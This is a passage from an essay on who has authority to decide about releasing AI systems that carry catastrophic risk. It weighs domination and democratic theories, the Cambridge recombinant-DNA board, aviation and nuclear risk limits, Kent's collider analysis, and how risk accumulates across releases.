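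They set two conditions for this kind of power. The powerful party can act at will, without needing independent justification, and it can act with impunity, without having to answer to the people affected. They think the companies in Arizona met both. The companies had moved their tests from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and nothing required them or the state to consult residents. Domination is worse the more people depend on the powerful party and the harder it is for them to leave the relationship. Someone who dislikes her swimming coach can find another, but nobody can move out of range of a global catastrophe, so a developer that could cause one would dominate people to a very high degree unless some outside body could stop it.

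This complaint holds even if the risk never causes harm and even if people are compensated. A developer could pay everyone for bearing the risk and still be free to impose a larger one next year. Maheshwari and Nyholm would therefore add to Hansson's fair system of risk-taking the condition that it must not involve domination. They would give people a part in the decision or an effective way to challenge it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* similarly recommends procedures that let the public contest AI companies' decisions and oblige the companies to respond.

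An obvious objection is that the theory covers too much. A man who throws a frisbee in a park also endangers strangers at his own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that he may dominate them slightly, but that the benefits of letting people play outweigh this. Their reply is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. If benefits can excuse the frisbee player, a developer will say that curing diseases excuses it too. Maheshwari and Nyholm offer no way to decide how large the benefits must be.

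It is also unclear how much the public's disagreement matters. The slave is unfree even if he is content with his master's decisions. Likewise, a public that welcomes the release lives under the developer's power if it could not have prevented it. In the method of isolation, one public wants delay and the other does not. On Pettit's and Kolodny's accounts, both publics have much the same complaint, and the objection mainly reveals it. On Waldron's account, the objection changes the situation, because people who all agree have nothing to settle by a vote.

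### Knowing better and being in charge

A developer may understand its system best and judge the risk accurately, but that would not show that it is entitled to decide for everyone. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know better than her neighbours what they should eat, but she cannot order them to eat it.

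One can ask the same question about the majority, since being numerous doesn't obviously put people in charge either. Estlund argues that a procedure has authority if it tends to do better than chance and its justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view, roughly every reasonable one. Hardly anyone would want to decide about a catastrophe by coin toss, even though a coin toss treats everybody equally. His defence of democracy therefore depends partly on how good its decisions tend to be.

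Richard Arneson thinks a majority's authority should rest entirely on its effects. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. Any system for exercising it must be justified by its results, including how well it protects people's rights. This seriously challenges the majority in the invented case. A woman who votes for delay decides about her own safety, but she also decides whether sick strangers will wait longer for a treatment. Arneson would say that denying her a vote does her no injustice if another arrangement would serve everyone better.

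Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to a right to competent government. He compares uninformed voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. In his view, people have a right that nobody make such high-stakes decisions about them incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan accepts that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but he argues that ignorance can disqualify people from ruling. By that standard, a majority that wants delay only because it wrongly puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has no authority. If the principle applies to companies, it may also disqualify a developer that reads ambiguous test results generously because it wants the revenue.

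### When the developer's estimate is correct

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, as the developer thinks, and everyone knows it. Brennan's worry about factual ignorance then no longer applies. The developer and the public still disagree about the limit on acceptable risk, which the developer puts at 0.5% and the public at 0.01%, and knowing the chance of catastrophe does not show which of them is right.

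Arneson can reply that a limit may be correct even though people disagree about it, and that what matters is reaching the correct decision. Waldron would object that people also disagree about which decisions are correct, so appealing to results restarts the argument. This is a good objection to a developer that simply declares its own limit correct. But people also disagree about which procedures are fair, so Waldron too must eventually rely on a judgement that others reject.

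The two sides often recommend the same thing. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, so a 0.1% chance of it means 1,000 expected deaths, and waiting would also cause deaths by delaying treatments. If waiting would cause 20,000 deaths, someone who judges by lives saved would favour release. Someone who believes in equal say could agree, because the majority's objection can be outweighed even if it counts in itself. If waiting would cause 1,100 deaths, the first person would still favour release, for an expected gain of 100 lives, but the second might think that gain too small to justify overriding the majority. None of the theories provides a number for how large the gain must be.

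Their deeper disagreement is about cases where the results are equal. Imagine a country whose law lets a husband make all of a couple's financial decisions, and a husband who always makes them wisely and for his wife's benefit. An instrumentalist can object that she might enjoy having a say or learn from it. If we stipulate that she would gain nothing of this kind, the instrumentalist has no objection left, but many people would still object on her behalf. It is less certain that this reaction applies to a company and a stranger on another continent, who have no close relationship.

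Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, look for support in experiments. Studies since the 1970s have found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if it went against them. In a 2019 study of an algorithm that divided goods within groups, people thought the results fairer when they could discuss and change them, though 80% of the groups changed nothing. People apparently value having a say even when they don't use it to change the result. But as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, the participants may just have discovered that the original division was the best available. Satisfaction is also an effect, so an instrumentalist can count it without conceding that an equal say matters in itself.

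### Whether these arguments apply to a company

Most of these philosophers were writing about governments, which command people and punish those who disobey. A developer may reply that it commands nobody, that it sells a lawful product, and that the public's representatives can write stricter rules if the public wants them. The economist Milton Friedman gave this reply a democratic basis in a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business. He argued that executives who pursue public goals with their shareholders' money act like unelected civil servants. A developer that held back a lawful product because of its own idea of the public interest would be open to that criticism.

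The reply is correct for most business decisions. Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people don't have a right to a say in everything that affects them. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Similarly, a company that discontinues a popular product may disappoint millions of customers without owing them a vote on the decision.

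The suitors, however, had no claim to marry her, whereas people do have a claim not to be exposed to serious danger. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss the philosopher John Oberdiek's account, in which imposing a risk on someone means claiming authority over their life, because it is like laying traps across paths they could otherwise have taken safely. A developer that exposes a whole population in this way makes a decision of public scale, even though it issues no orders. Friedman's criticism then counts against release at least as much as against delay, since unelected executives make the decision either way. If they wait, a legislature can still overrule them, but it could not undo a catastrophe caused by release.

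Obedience to the law is also a weaker defence when the legislature has never considered the hazard, because it has not then decided to permit it. The tests in Chandler were an intermediate case, because the state had approved them. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that officials did so without involving the residents. But Arizona's voters had elected a government, and no law could have authority if every neighbourhood could disregard it for lack of consultation. The company could therefore reasonably have directed the family to the state. A developer whose release endangers people in other countries cannot give them that answer if their countries had no part in making the law.

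The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs new forms of public control. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues that broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, use resources in ways that lead to injustice, and fail to remedy the injustices that motivate it. He also argues that AI doesn't meet the conditions that would call for democratic legitimation. Those conditions are coercive power, pervasive impact and involvement in cooperative systems, as Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Himmelreich thinks AI creates no new coercion, and that its apparent impact comes from the social structures around it.

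Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it, and that this is a broader kind of coercion. They add that a system's impact can't be separated from that of the society that builds and uses it. Their use of "coercion" is too broad, since by that standard electricity coerces people too. But the case of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on it, because a release that might kill people who never use the system has a pervasive potential impact. Himmelreich's argument is much more persuasive about a program that sorts loan applications than about such a release.

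His conclusion is also milder than his title, since he thinks the question is how to democratize AI rather than whether to. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of involving more people in more decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise favours indirect oversight, because mass participation could be slow and costly and would burden citizens. Maas and Moreno Inglés themselves support representative groups rather than participation by everyone, though they want those groups to be able to refuse a system altogether. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but grant that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither holds that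 a developer may decide alone about a danger to everyone.

A developer cannot give its decisions democratic authority by organising its own public process. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) criticises companies such as Anthropic for writing the principles that govern their systems' behaviour. It regards this as a political choice made for the public without their involvement, and proposes a public process for drafting the principles. *Power to the People?* (2022) is firmer about who must convene such a process, arguing that citizens in a democracy hold rights and are the ultimate source of authority, so activities arranged by a private company cannot replace democratic politics. A company consultation may improve a decision, but the company chooses the participants and the questions, and can usually ignore the answers.

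### Opinions and decisions

A poll is not a directive, so a developer that acts against one has not disobeyed anyone. If a legislature passed a law delaying the hypothetical release, the law would specify how long the developer must wait, what it must do in the meantime and who can lift the restriction. A poll finding that 60% of people want a delay specifies none of these. Respondents answered a question that somebody else wrote, and they had little reason to think about the consequences because they knew that nothing would happen as a direct result. Next month's poll may have a different result, but it would not repeal this one.

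The arguments for an equal say are about who should decide, so they count against a developer that settles a public question by itself. But they do not show that the developer must obey the answers of a thousand survey respondents. For Waldron, a majority has authority because it won a vote in which everyone could take part, and most people have no part in a survey.

The majority's opinion can still give the developer a reason to wait. It shows that the question is in dispute, and therefore that a body with authority ought to settle it. If the developer rushes out an irreversible release before a legislature can act, the legislature can no longer decide whether the release should happen. This reason is weaker than a duty to obey, and it may weaken further over time, for example if the legislature debates the matter and decides to do nothing, or ignores it for ten years.

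### The United States in autumn 2026

In the polls of September and October 2026, majorities of Americans welcomed a slowdown in AI or thought its development was too fast. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. A developer that wanted to continue could argue that the president spoke for the public because it had elected him, while its critics could cite the polls as evidence of the public's view.

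The president's claim rests on his election, which was a decision with legal force. A representative may also act against current opinion. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their member of parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. But Americans voted in November 2024, nearly two years before these polls, and on many subjects at once. More importantly, the president opposed a slowdown but did not order a release. His position left companies free to continue or to wait, and a company that slowed down voluntarily would not have defied him in any legal sense.

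The polls were directly about AI, and they suggest that the president's reason was not widely shared. Slightly fewer than half of respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. They may have disapproved because of jobs, schools or data centres, so the 67% figure does not show what they wanted instead. His opponents could not claim to speak for them either, because few people thought either party was better at dealing with AI.

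So neither the president nor the polls had settled the matter on the public's behalf. The president had authority, but voters had not given it to him to decide this question, and the polls had none. An act of Congress would have come much closer to a public decision, and voters were about to choose a new Congress in November. One respondent, a teacher in Utah, objected to the existing policy because "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Her complaint, like Pettit's, is about unchecked power, and a company could not answer it by proving that its next model was safe.

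### The Cambridge board

Half a century earlier, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had decided a similar dispute. Harvard, a private university, planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, the subject of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how little the public heard about it. In February 1976 Harvard announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned a renovation for work on cells, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long quarrelled with the university.

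The city council held hearings on June 23 and July 7, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. James Watson and Paul Berg, two leading biologists, wrote to the mayor because they feared a complete ban. After the second hearing, the council imposed a moratorium on the research and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. (Scheffler gives the moratorium's length as three months, and *A Controversy On Tape* as six.) The council could do this because cities had broad powers to protect public health, which applied to both private and public institutions.

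Some people wanted a board made up of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this in a letter to the council because he thought it would set the members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board's nine members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic who specialised in science policy. They met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides. Scheffler reports that the board saw itself as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

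In January 1977, the board recommended letting the research proceed in laboratories at the second-highest of four containment levels, under National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines with extra restrictions, according to The Harvard Crimson. Many of the restrictions came from reports by other groups. The city's rules also required the committees overseeing the research to include laboratory technicians, and required safety training for workers, according to the National Library of Medicine. Two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, both said they were impressed with the board's work.

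The board argued that the inner circles of the scientific establishment should not be the ones to weigh the risks against the benefits, though it didn't claim to know more biology than Harvard. It also thought its membership had helped, because its members had never worried that the universities would lose funds or researchers. This illustrates Christiano's point about bias. The outcome also casts doubt on the common fear that lay people will forbid whatever alarms them, though a single board with five months to study and access to experts cannot show what an ordinary electorate would do.

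Instrumentalists can also cite the Cambridge case. Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the biotechnology industry by giving investors a stable environment. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. Federal guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal grants, but the local rules did. Arneson can accept Cambridge's procedure if it was good because it produced safe research and a prosperous industry. Waldron and Christiano would consider it a fair way to decide even if the industry had moved elsewhere.

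The case differs from the polls because somebody was responsible for a decision. The council had legal power and appointed a body to study the question, which led to rules that Harvard had to follow. Mayor Vellucci's alarm in June and the city's rules the following year both expressed disagreement with Harvard's original plan, but only the rules had authority over Harvard.

### Whose public counts

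During the dispute, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee asked why people were talking only about Cambridge. If an organism escaped, he said, they might as well be talking about the world. He meant to play down the danger to the city, but his remark suggests that Cambridge's public was too small a group to decide. The city could protect its residents from a leak into its sewers, but it had no standing to accept the risk of a worldwide epidemic on behalf of people in Brazil.

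Stern and Fineberg's committee asked who "the public" is and whether everyone or only representatives of each segment should take part, and answered that this depends on the purpose and the decision. That advice is workable for a waste site, where an agency can list the neighbours, but much less workable for a global risk. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the people affected by a system such as ChatGPT are not the citizens of any one state. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone whom a decision might affect should have a say, almost everyone in the world should have a say in almost everything. He reasoned that we cannot tell whom a decision will affect until we know what the options are and which one wins. His conclusion is hard to avoid for a catastrophe that could reach every country, even if it seems extravagant for a local bus route.

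Christiano has resisted global democracy partly because people in different countries usually have very unequal stakes in a decision, and an equal vote is fair only when stakes are roughly equal. But everyone would die in a catastrophe that killed all of humanity, so people's stakes in avoiding one are about as equal as they could be. The benefits of a release are less equal, since a patient in a rich country may get a new treatment years before one in a poor country. By Christiano's standard, the case for a worldwide vote would be stronger for the danger of a release than for almost any other political question, though no existing institution could hold such a vote.

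Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority of them is about 2%. Even a clear act of Congress could not consent on everyone else's behalf to being endangered by an American developer. Congress has a better claim to forbid a release than to authorise one, because forbidding it denies foreigners possible benefits they had no right to receive, while authorising it exposes them to a danger they have a claim against. The difference is not absolute, since a foreign patient who will die during the delay may object that Americans are deciding her fate without asking her. On Arneson's view, her death counts just as much as one the system causes.

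The domination argument fits children badly. Pettit's theory is about relations between adults, as Maheshwari and Nyholm acknowledge, but in their own example the car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. They suggest that the wrong done to a child may instead be the neglect of a duty of care. If so, his parents' complaint is partly that the company dominated them and partly that it failed to look after him. A poll of adults also leaves children out, although they have more years to lose than their parents do. Parents can speak for their children, but they may discount a danger that will arrive when the children are grown.

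People who are not yet born cannot vote, object or challenge a decision after it has harmed them. Kolodny's and Pettit's theories concern relations between people who can in principle answer one another, so it is uncertain whether they apply across generations. Some governments appoint a representative for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block a decision. Such a representative would not necessarily side with today's majority for delay. A catastrophe could leave future people far worse off or prevent them from existing, but they might also inherit the benefits of a successful release, and nobody can poll them on what risk they would accept.

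## Setting an acceptable level of risk from several views

Whoever has authority over a release still has to decide how much risk to allow. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set their limits as probabilities long ago, so those limits are a natural place to start.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits from several industries, including US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, this probability is the number of times a failure is expected to happen during the working lives of all aircraft of a given type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A thousand aircraft that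 each fly 60,000 hours will fly 60 million hours in total, so a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever happening to any of them. The calculation covers one kind of failure at a time, so an aircraft that could fail catastrophically in several ways carries a higher total risk.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the FAA, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The public can comment on the related rules. For the latest revision, working groups of an advisory committee made recommendations before the FAA published a draft and allowed 90 days for comments. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), almost all the organisations that responded asked for rules closer to the European ones, so that manufacturers wouldn't have to satisfy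 two standards. The consultation was about how manufacturers should assess their aircraft, so it doesn't show that passengers ever preferred one in a billion to one in a hundred million.

Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year (one year of operation at one plant) and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The British public had an indirect part in this, through a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. The inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, which the Executive first did in 1988. The US nuclear regulator consulted the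 public when it set its own safety goals.

If the catastrophe in the invented case would kill everyone exposed to it, the developer's limit of 0.5% is 50 times the level of risk that is unacceptable at a British nuclear plant. The comparison is rough because the developer's limit applies to one release, while the British level applies to one year of a plant's operation. The release may also have much larger benefits than one power station.

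Regulators have not derived their limits from any common principle. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied figures from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in activities such as driving, as Starr did, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary widely. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British authorities accept an annual chance of one in a million in the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities consider one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. If engineering alone could determine how much risk is acceptable, two careful countries would be unlikely to differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

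### Kent's limit for a global catastrophe

None of these limits was meant for an accident that could kill everyone. The physicist Adrian Kent tried to work out a limit for one after a dispute over a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that there were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk, since cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

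One group's main upper bound on the risk was one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it called "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the world's population of about six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives 60,000 for the other group's weakest bound, one in 100,000. Kent thought it clear that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it with two standard assumptions from risk analysis: that many deaths at once are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size.

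Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which by his summary did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. That is 0.000005 expected deaths per year. To keep the expected number of deaths equally low, an accident that would kill six billion people must have a probability of no more than

0.000005 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year,

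or one in a million billion. Kent concluded that the limit should be far below even this, because people have reason to be especially averse to losing everyone. It becomes stricter still if future lives count. Ten billion people living for 100 years each, over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, make 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is about ten million times the number alive today, so the limit falls to about 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

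Kent considered several objections. One was that he counted the costs of a catastrophe but not the benefits of the experiment. He conceded that benefits might justify a looser limit, but argued that the risk would then be worth taking rather than negligible, and the physicists had claimed it was negligible. Another was that asteroids already pose an extinction risk of perhaps one in a billion per year, so a smaller artificial risk hardly matters. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

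Kent's derivation shows that the physicists' bounds and the waste policy were inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong. One could make them consistent by deciding that the waste policy was much too strict. The limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> is also almost impossible to verify, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is probably much larger. A regulator that took the limit literally would have to forbid every activity for which anyone could describe a route to extinction. Kent thought it was too early to assume this, and believed that more research before the collider started could have reduced the bounds substantially.

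Kent's case for outside scrutiny does not depend on his own figure for acceptable risk. One of the groups said in the first version of its paper that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the group removed the phrase and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had relied partly on the original version when it authorised the collider, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. He objected that scientists chosen by the laboratory were using their personal standards to decide what risk to humanity was acceptable. He wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He also thought that policy on catastrophic risk should follow the majority's view of how much future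 lives matter, whatever that view was.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues made an early case for applying such limits to AI. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. If a company fixes one in advance, it can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. However, the company then has a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. To counter this, they suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. One person might estimate how much an AI system would help a terrorist acquire a biological agent, and another how much it would help the terrorist release the agent, so that neither knows what answer would allow the company to deploy the system.

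In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a system. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which several developers have published. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds because they can test a system's abilities more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But Koessler and colleagues regarded regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the risk thresholds.

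Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that much of this was still unresolved. Capability thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible, not how probable it is. Developers often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests or for safeguards that fail. There is no agreed way to combine different risks into a verdict on a whole system, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise acceptable release. They list problems without proposing solutions, but they include affected members of the public among those who should help define acceptable risk.

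For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set the limits. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, about 70% of them from a network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), although many skipped some.

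| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts disagreed with leaving thresholds to AI companies more than with any other statement in the survey. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

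Yet when Schuett and colleagues asked who should provide input, the public received the lowest rating of the six groups listed, at 0.66, compared with 1.12 for AI companies and 1.43 for academic and research institutions. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to give less weight to the public's estimates of risk, but not to its views on how much risk is acceptable.

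The researchers also held an online consultation open to anyone, which attracted 45 participants. At least three of them had also answered the expert survey. Participants had to log in and write answers to technical questions, for example about thresholds based on the computing power used to train a system. The consultation therefore shows little about how much risk the public would accept.

### Five rules for the same release

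Different ways of combining these ideas lead to different decisions about the invented release, even though the facts are the same.

| Rule | What the developer compares | Result | Kind of reason the disagreement gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own figures | its 0.1% estimate with its 0.5% limit | proceed | none |
| Pooled estimate | 0.86% or 0.30% with its 0.5% limit | stop if it averages probabilities, proceed if it averages log-odds | evidential |
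| Public's limit | its 0.1% estimate with the public's 0.01% limit | stop | a reason in itself |
| Heavier burden of proof | the highest risk it cannot rule out with its 0.5% limit | stop, unless it can rule out the experts' 1% and everything else above 0.5% | evidential, or a reason in itself |
| Approval | nothing, because an authorised body decides | wait for the decision | a reason in itself, about who decides |

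A developer might also adopt any of the last four rules for an instrumental reason, such as avoiding a boycott or a new law.

A developer that relies on its own figures can decide quickly, and it usually knows more about its system than anyone else. This is sensible for risks that fall only on the developer, but when other people bear the risk, the developer has a conflict of interest because it measures the risk, sets the standard and profits if the system passes. It can cheat without changing its published limit, for instance by leaving a type of accident out of the estimate or by counting only the risk its system adds to what its rivals' systems already pose.

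Pooling the estimates corrects some of this bias without requiring the developer to give up its own view of what is acceptable. However, a developer that sees the estimates first can choose an averaging method that gives the verdict it wants. It can also invite experts it expects to agree with it. Opponents can manipulate the result too. With the weights used earlier and averaged probabilities, the release fails whenever the public's estimate is above 1.4%, and rewording a questionnaire could easily move the estimate past that point. The developer should therefore publish the experts' names, the weights and the formula before it collects any estimates.

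It is sensible to judge the developer's estimate by the public's limit, because the people who know the system then estimate the danger and the people who would bear it decide how much is too much. If the public sets the limit because it has a claim to be asked or to an equal say, its disagreement counts in itself. But a developer held to that limit may be tempted to lower its estimate to 0.01%. Whoever writes the survey could also influence the limit by describing the benefits generously or leaving them out. Even if the survey is fair, using the median answer as the limit has odd effects, since up to half the public may want a stricter limit, while a patient who needs the system may accept a much higher risk.

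This rule can also be too permissive. In the reverse case, where the developer would accept a risk of 1% and the public would accept 5%, the rule would allow a release that exceeds the developer's own limit. A developer can avoid this by applying whichever limit is stricter.

A heavier burden of proof changes what the developer has to show. Kent proposed a version of this in which a decision-maker who knows only that a risk is no higher than some figure asks whether they would go ahead if it were exactly that high. In the invented case, the developer must treat the experts' 1% as possible and stop, unless it has evidence that rules that figure out. Someone may favour this rule because the experts' disagreement shows that the estimate is uncertain, or because a developer that endangers people against their will owes them a stronger justification than it would owe to volunteers.

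The burden can be very hard to meet. A developer would need about 600 safe, comparable releases to be 95% confident, from its record alone, that the risk per release is below its limit of 0.5%. If the risk were 0.5%, the chance of getting through 600 independent releases without a catastrophe would be about 5%. For the public's limit of 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 releases. The physicists could use the Moon's history as a very long series of trials, but nobody has a similar record for a new AI system.

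The developer must rely on arguments instead. Opponents can exploit this by demanding proof that no argument could provide, and the developer can exploit it by producing a long document that looks like proof. In several industries, companies write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases suit mature technologies better than AI and cannot rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety. The rule works best if someone with no stake in the release states in advance what evidence would be enough and considers how many people might die if the release is delayed.

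Requiring approval from an authorised body is the only one of the five rules that lets someone other than the developer, the party that profits, settle the dispute. The body can respond to people who disagree about the limit as well as about the facts. But it may depend on the developer for information, or on staff who hope to work for the developer later. A government could also refuse approval to protect a favoured competitor, or grant it too easily for fear of falling behind another country. These dangers may partly explain why the experts in the survey did not want governments to set thresholds alone.

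An approval body still needs the other rules, because it must choose a risk estimate and a limit. It could reasonably ask a representative sample of the people exposed how much risk they would accept, then set the limit before seeing the application. Independent experts could then pool their estimates with the developer's.

### How risk accumulates

A limit on each release doesn't limit the total risk, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a regulator allows a 2% chance of catastrophe per release, and the releases are independent. After 35 of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

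1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 51%.

Five developers could reach this total with seven releases each, and each could truthfully say it had never exceeded the limit. Lower limits postpone the problem: if all 35 releases were at the invented developer's limit of 0.5%, the total would be about 16%, and it would pass 50% with the 139th release.

One group of physicists who defended the collider made a mistake of this kind. They put an upper bound of one in 50 million on the risk of destroying the Earth over ten years, and inferred that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound allowed for a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. If the risk were exactly at the bound in every decade, the total would be about 63%.

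Real releases are not fully independent. If all 35 systems shared one possible flaw, and either all of them or none would cause a catastrophe, the total risk would be only 2%. The first release would show which was true, and the rest would add no danger. But each new AI system is usually more capable than the last, so a later one may be dangerous in a way that earlier ones could not be.

For the same reason, a good record is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% per release. After 34 releases without a catastrophe, the probability that it is 2% falls only from 50% to about 34%, even if all the systems are alike. People in aviation learn much more from its record, because investigators can study a crash and regulators can change the rules. The FAA made its 2024 revision partly because system failures had caused accidents and incidents. A catastrophe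 that killed most of humanity might leave nobody to learn from it.

The way developers measure risk can hide how it accumulates. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now assess marginal risk, the amount by which a release raises the risk above a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If the baseline rises with every release, each new system may seem to add little while the total risk keeps growing. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. Koessler and colleagues saw a related danger in taking into account the systems that competitors will probably release. Each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

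One remedy is to limit the total risk. US regulators used to set separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch, at 30 in a million each. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the combined risk, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A regulator could allow a total risk of 1% for all the AI releases of a decade. If it expected 35 releases and divided the risk equally, each could carry about 0.029%. The invented release, at 0.1%, would carry about three and a half times its share, although it is well within the developer's own limit.

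No developer can enforce a limit on total risk by itself, because its rivals may use up the whole allowance before it releases anything. Somebody with authority over all the developers would have to divide the allowance and decide whether a system that might cure a disease deserves a larger share than one that writes advertisements.

A limit on total risk also affects how to survey the public, because a respondent's limit may cover one release or many. If she would accept a 0.01% risk from the whole industry over her lifetime, 35 releases at 0.01% each would add up to about 35 times her limit, even though each release alone appears to be within it. A survey question should therefore state which developers and what period it covers.

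## How AI developers have treated public disagreement

An AI developer can say that it values public opinion even if no answer from the public would change its plans. Four questions help show whether the developer is sincere. Did it publish its risk estimate and its risk limit? Did it ask the public about that limit? Did it say beforehand what answer would change its decision? Did it change anything afterwards?

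### What a good answer looks like

In the invented case, the developer could answer each question well or offer a cheap substitute.

| Question | Good answer | Cheap substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Did it publish its estimate and its limit? | It publishes 0.1% and 0.5%, and explains how it reached them | It calls the risk "acceptable" and gives no figure |
| Did it ask about the limit? | It asks for the highest chance of catastrophe people would accept for the stated benefits | It asks which risks worry people most |
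| Did it say what would change its decision? | It promises to wait a year if most of the sample still objects at 0.1% | It promises to consider the answers |
| Did it change anything? | It waits, or publishes its reasons for going ahead anyway | It lists projects it had already started |

Bad timing or too narrow a subject can spoil an otherwise well-designed consultation. A developer that has already announced a release date will tend to count agreement as support and treat disagreement as a sign that it should explain itself better. If the developer asks only how a chatbot should talk about politics, the answers may improve the chatbot, but someone who wants the release delayed has no way to say so in the consultation.

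A developer that treats public opinion only as evidence about the danger has more reason to ask people which weaknesses they have noticed than how much risk they would accept. A developer may also have good reasons to override a majority. In either case, it should explain its position before it asks, so that people know what their answers can affect.

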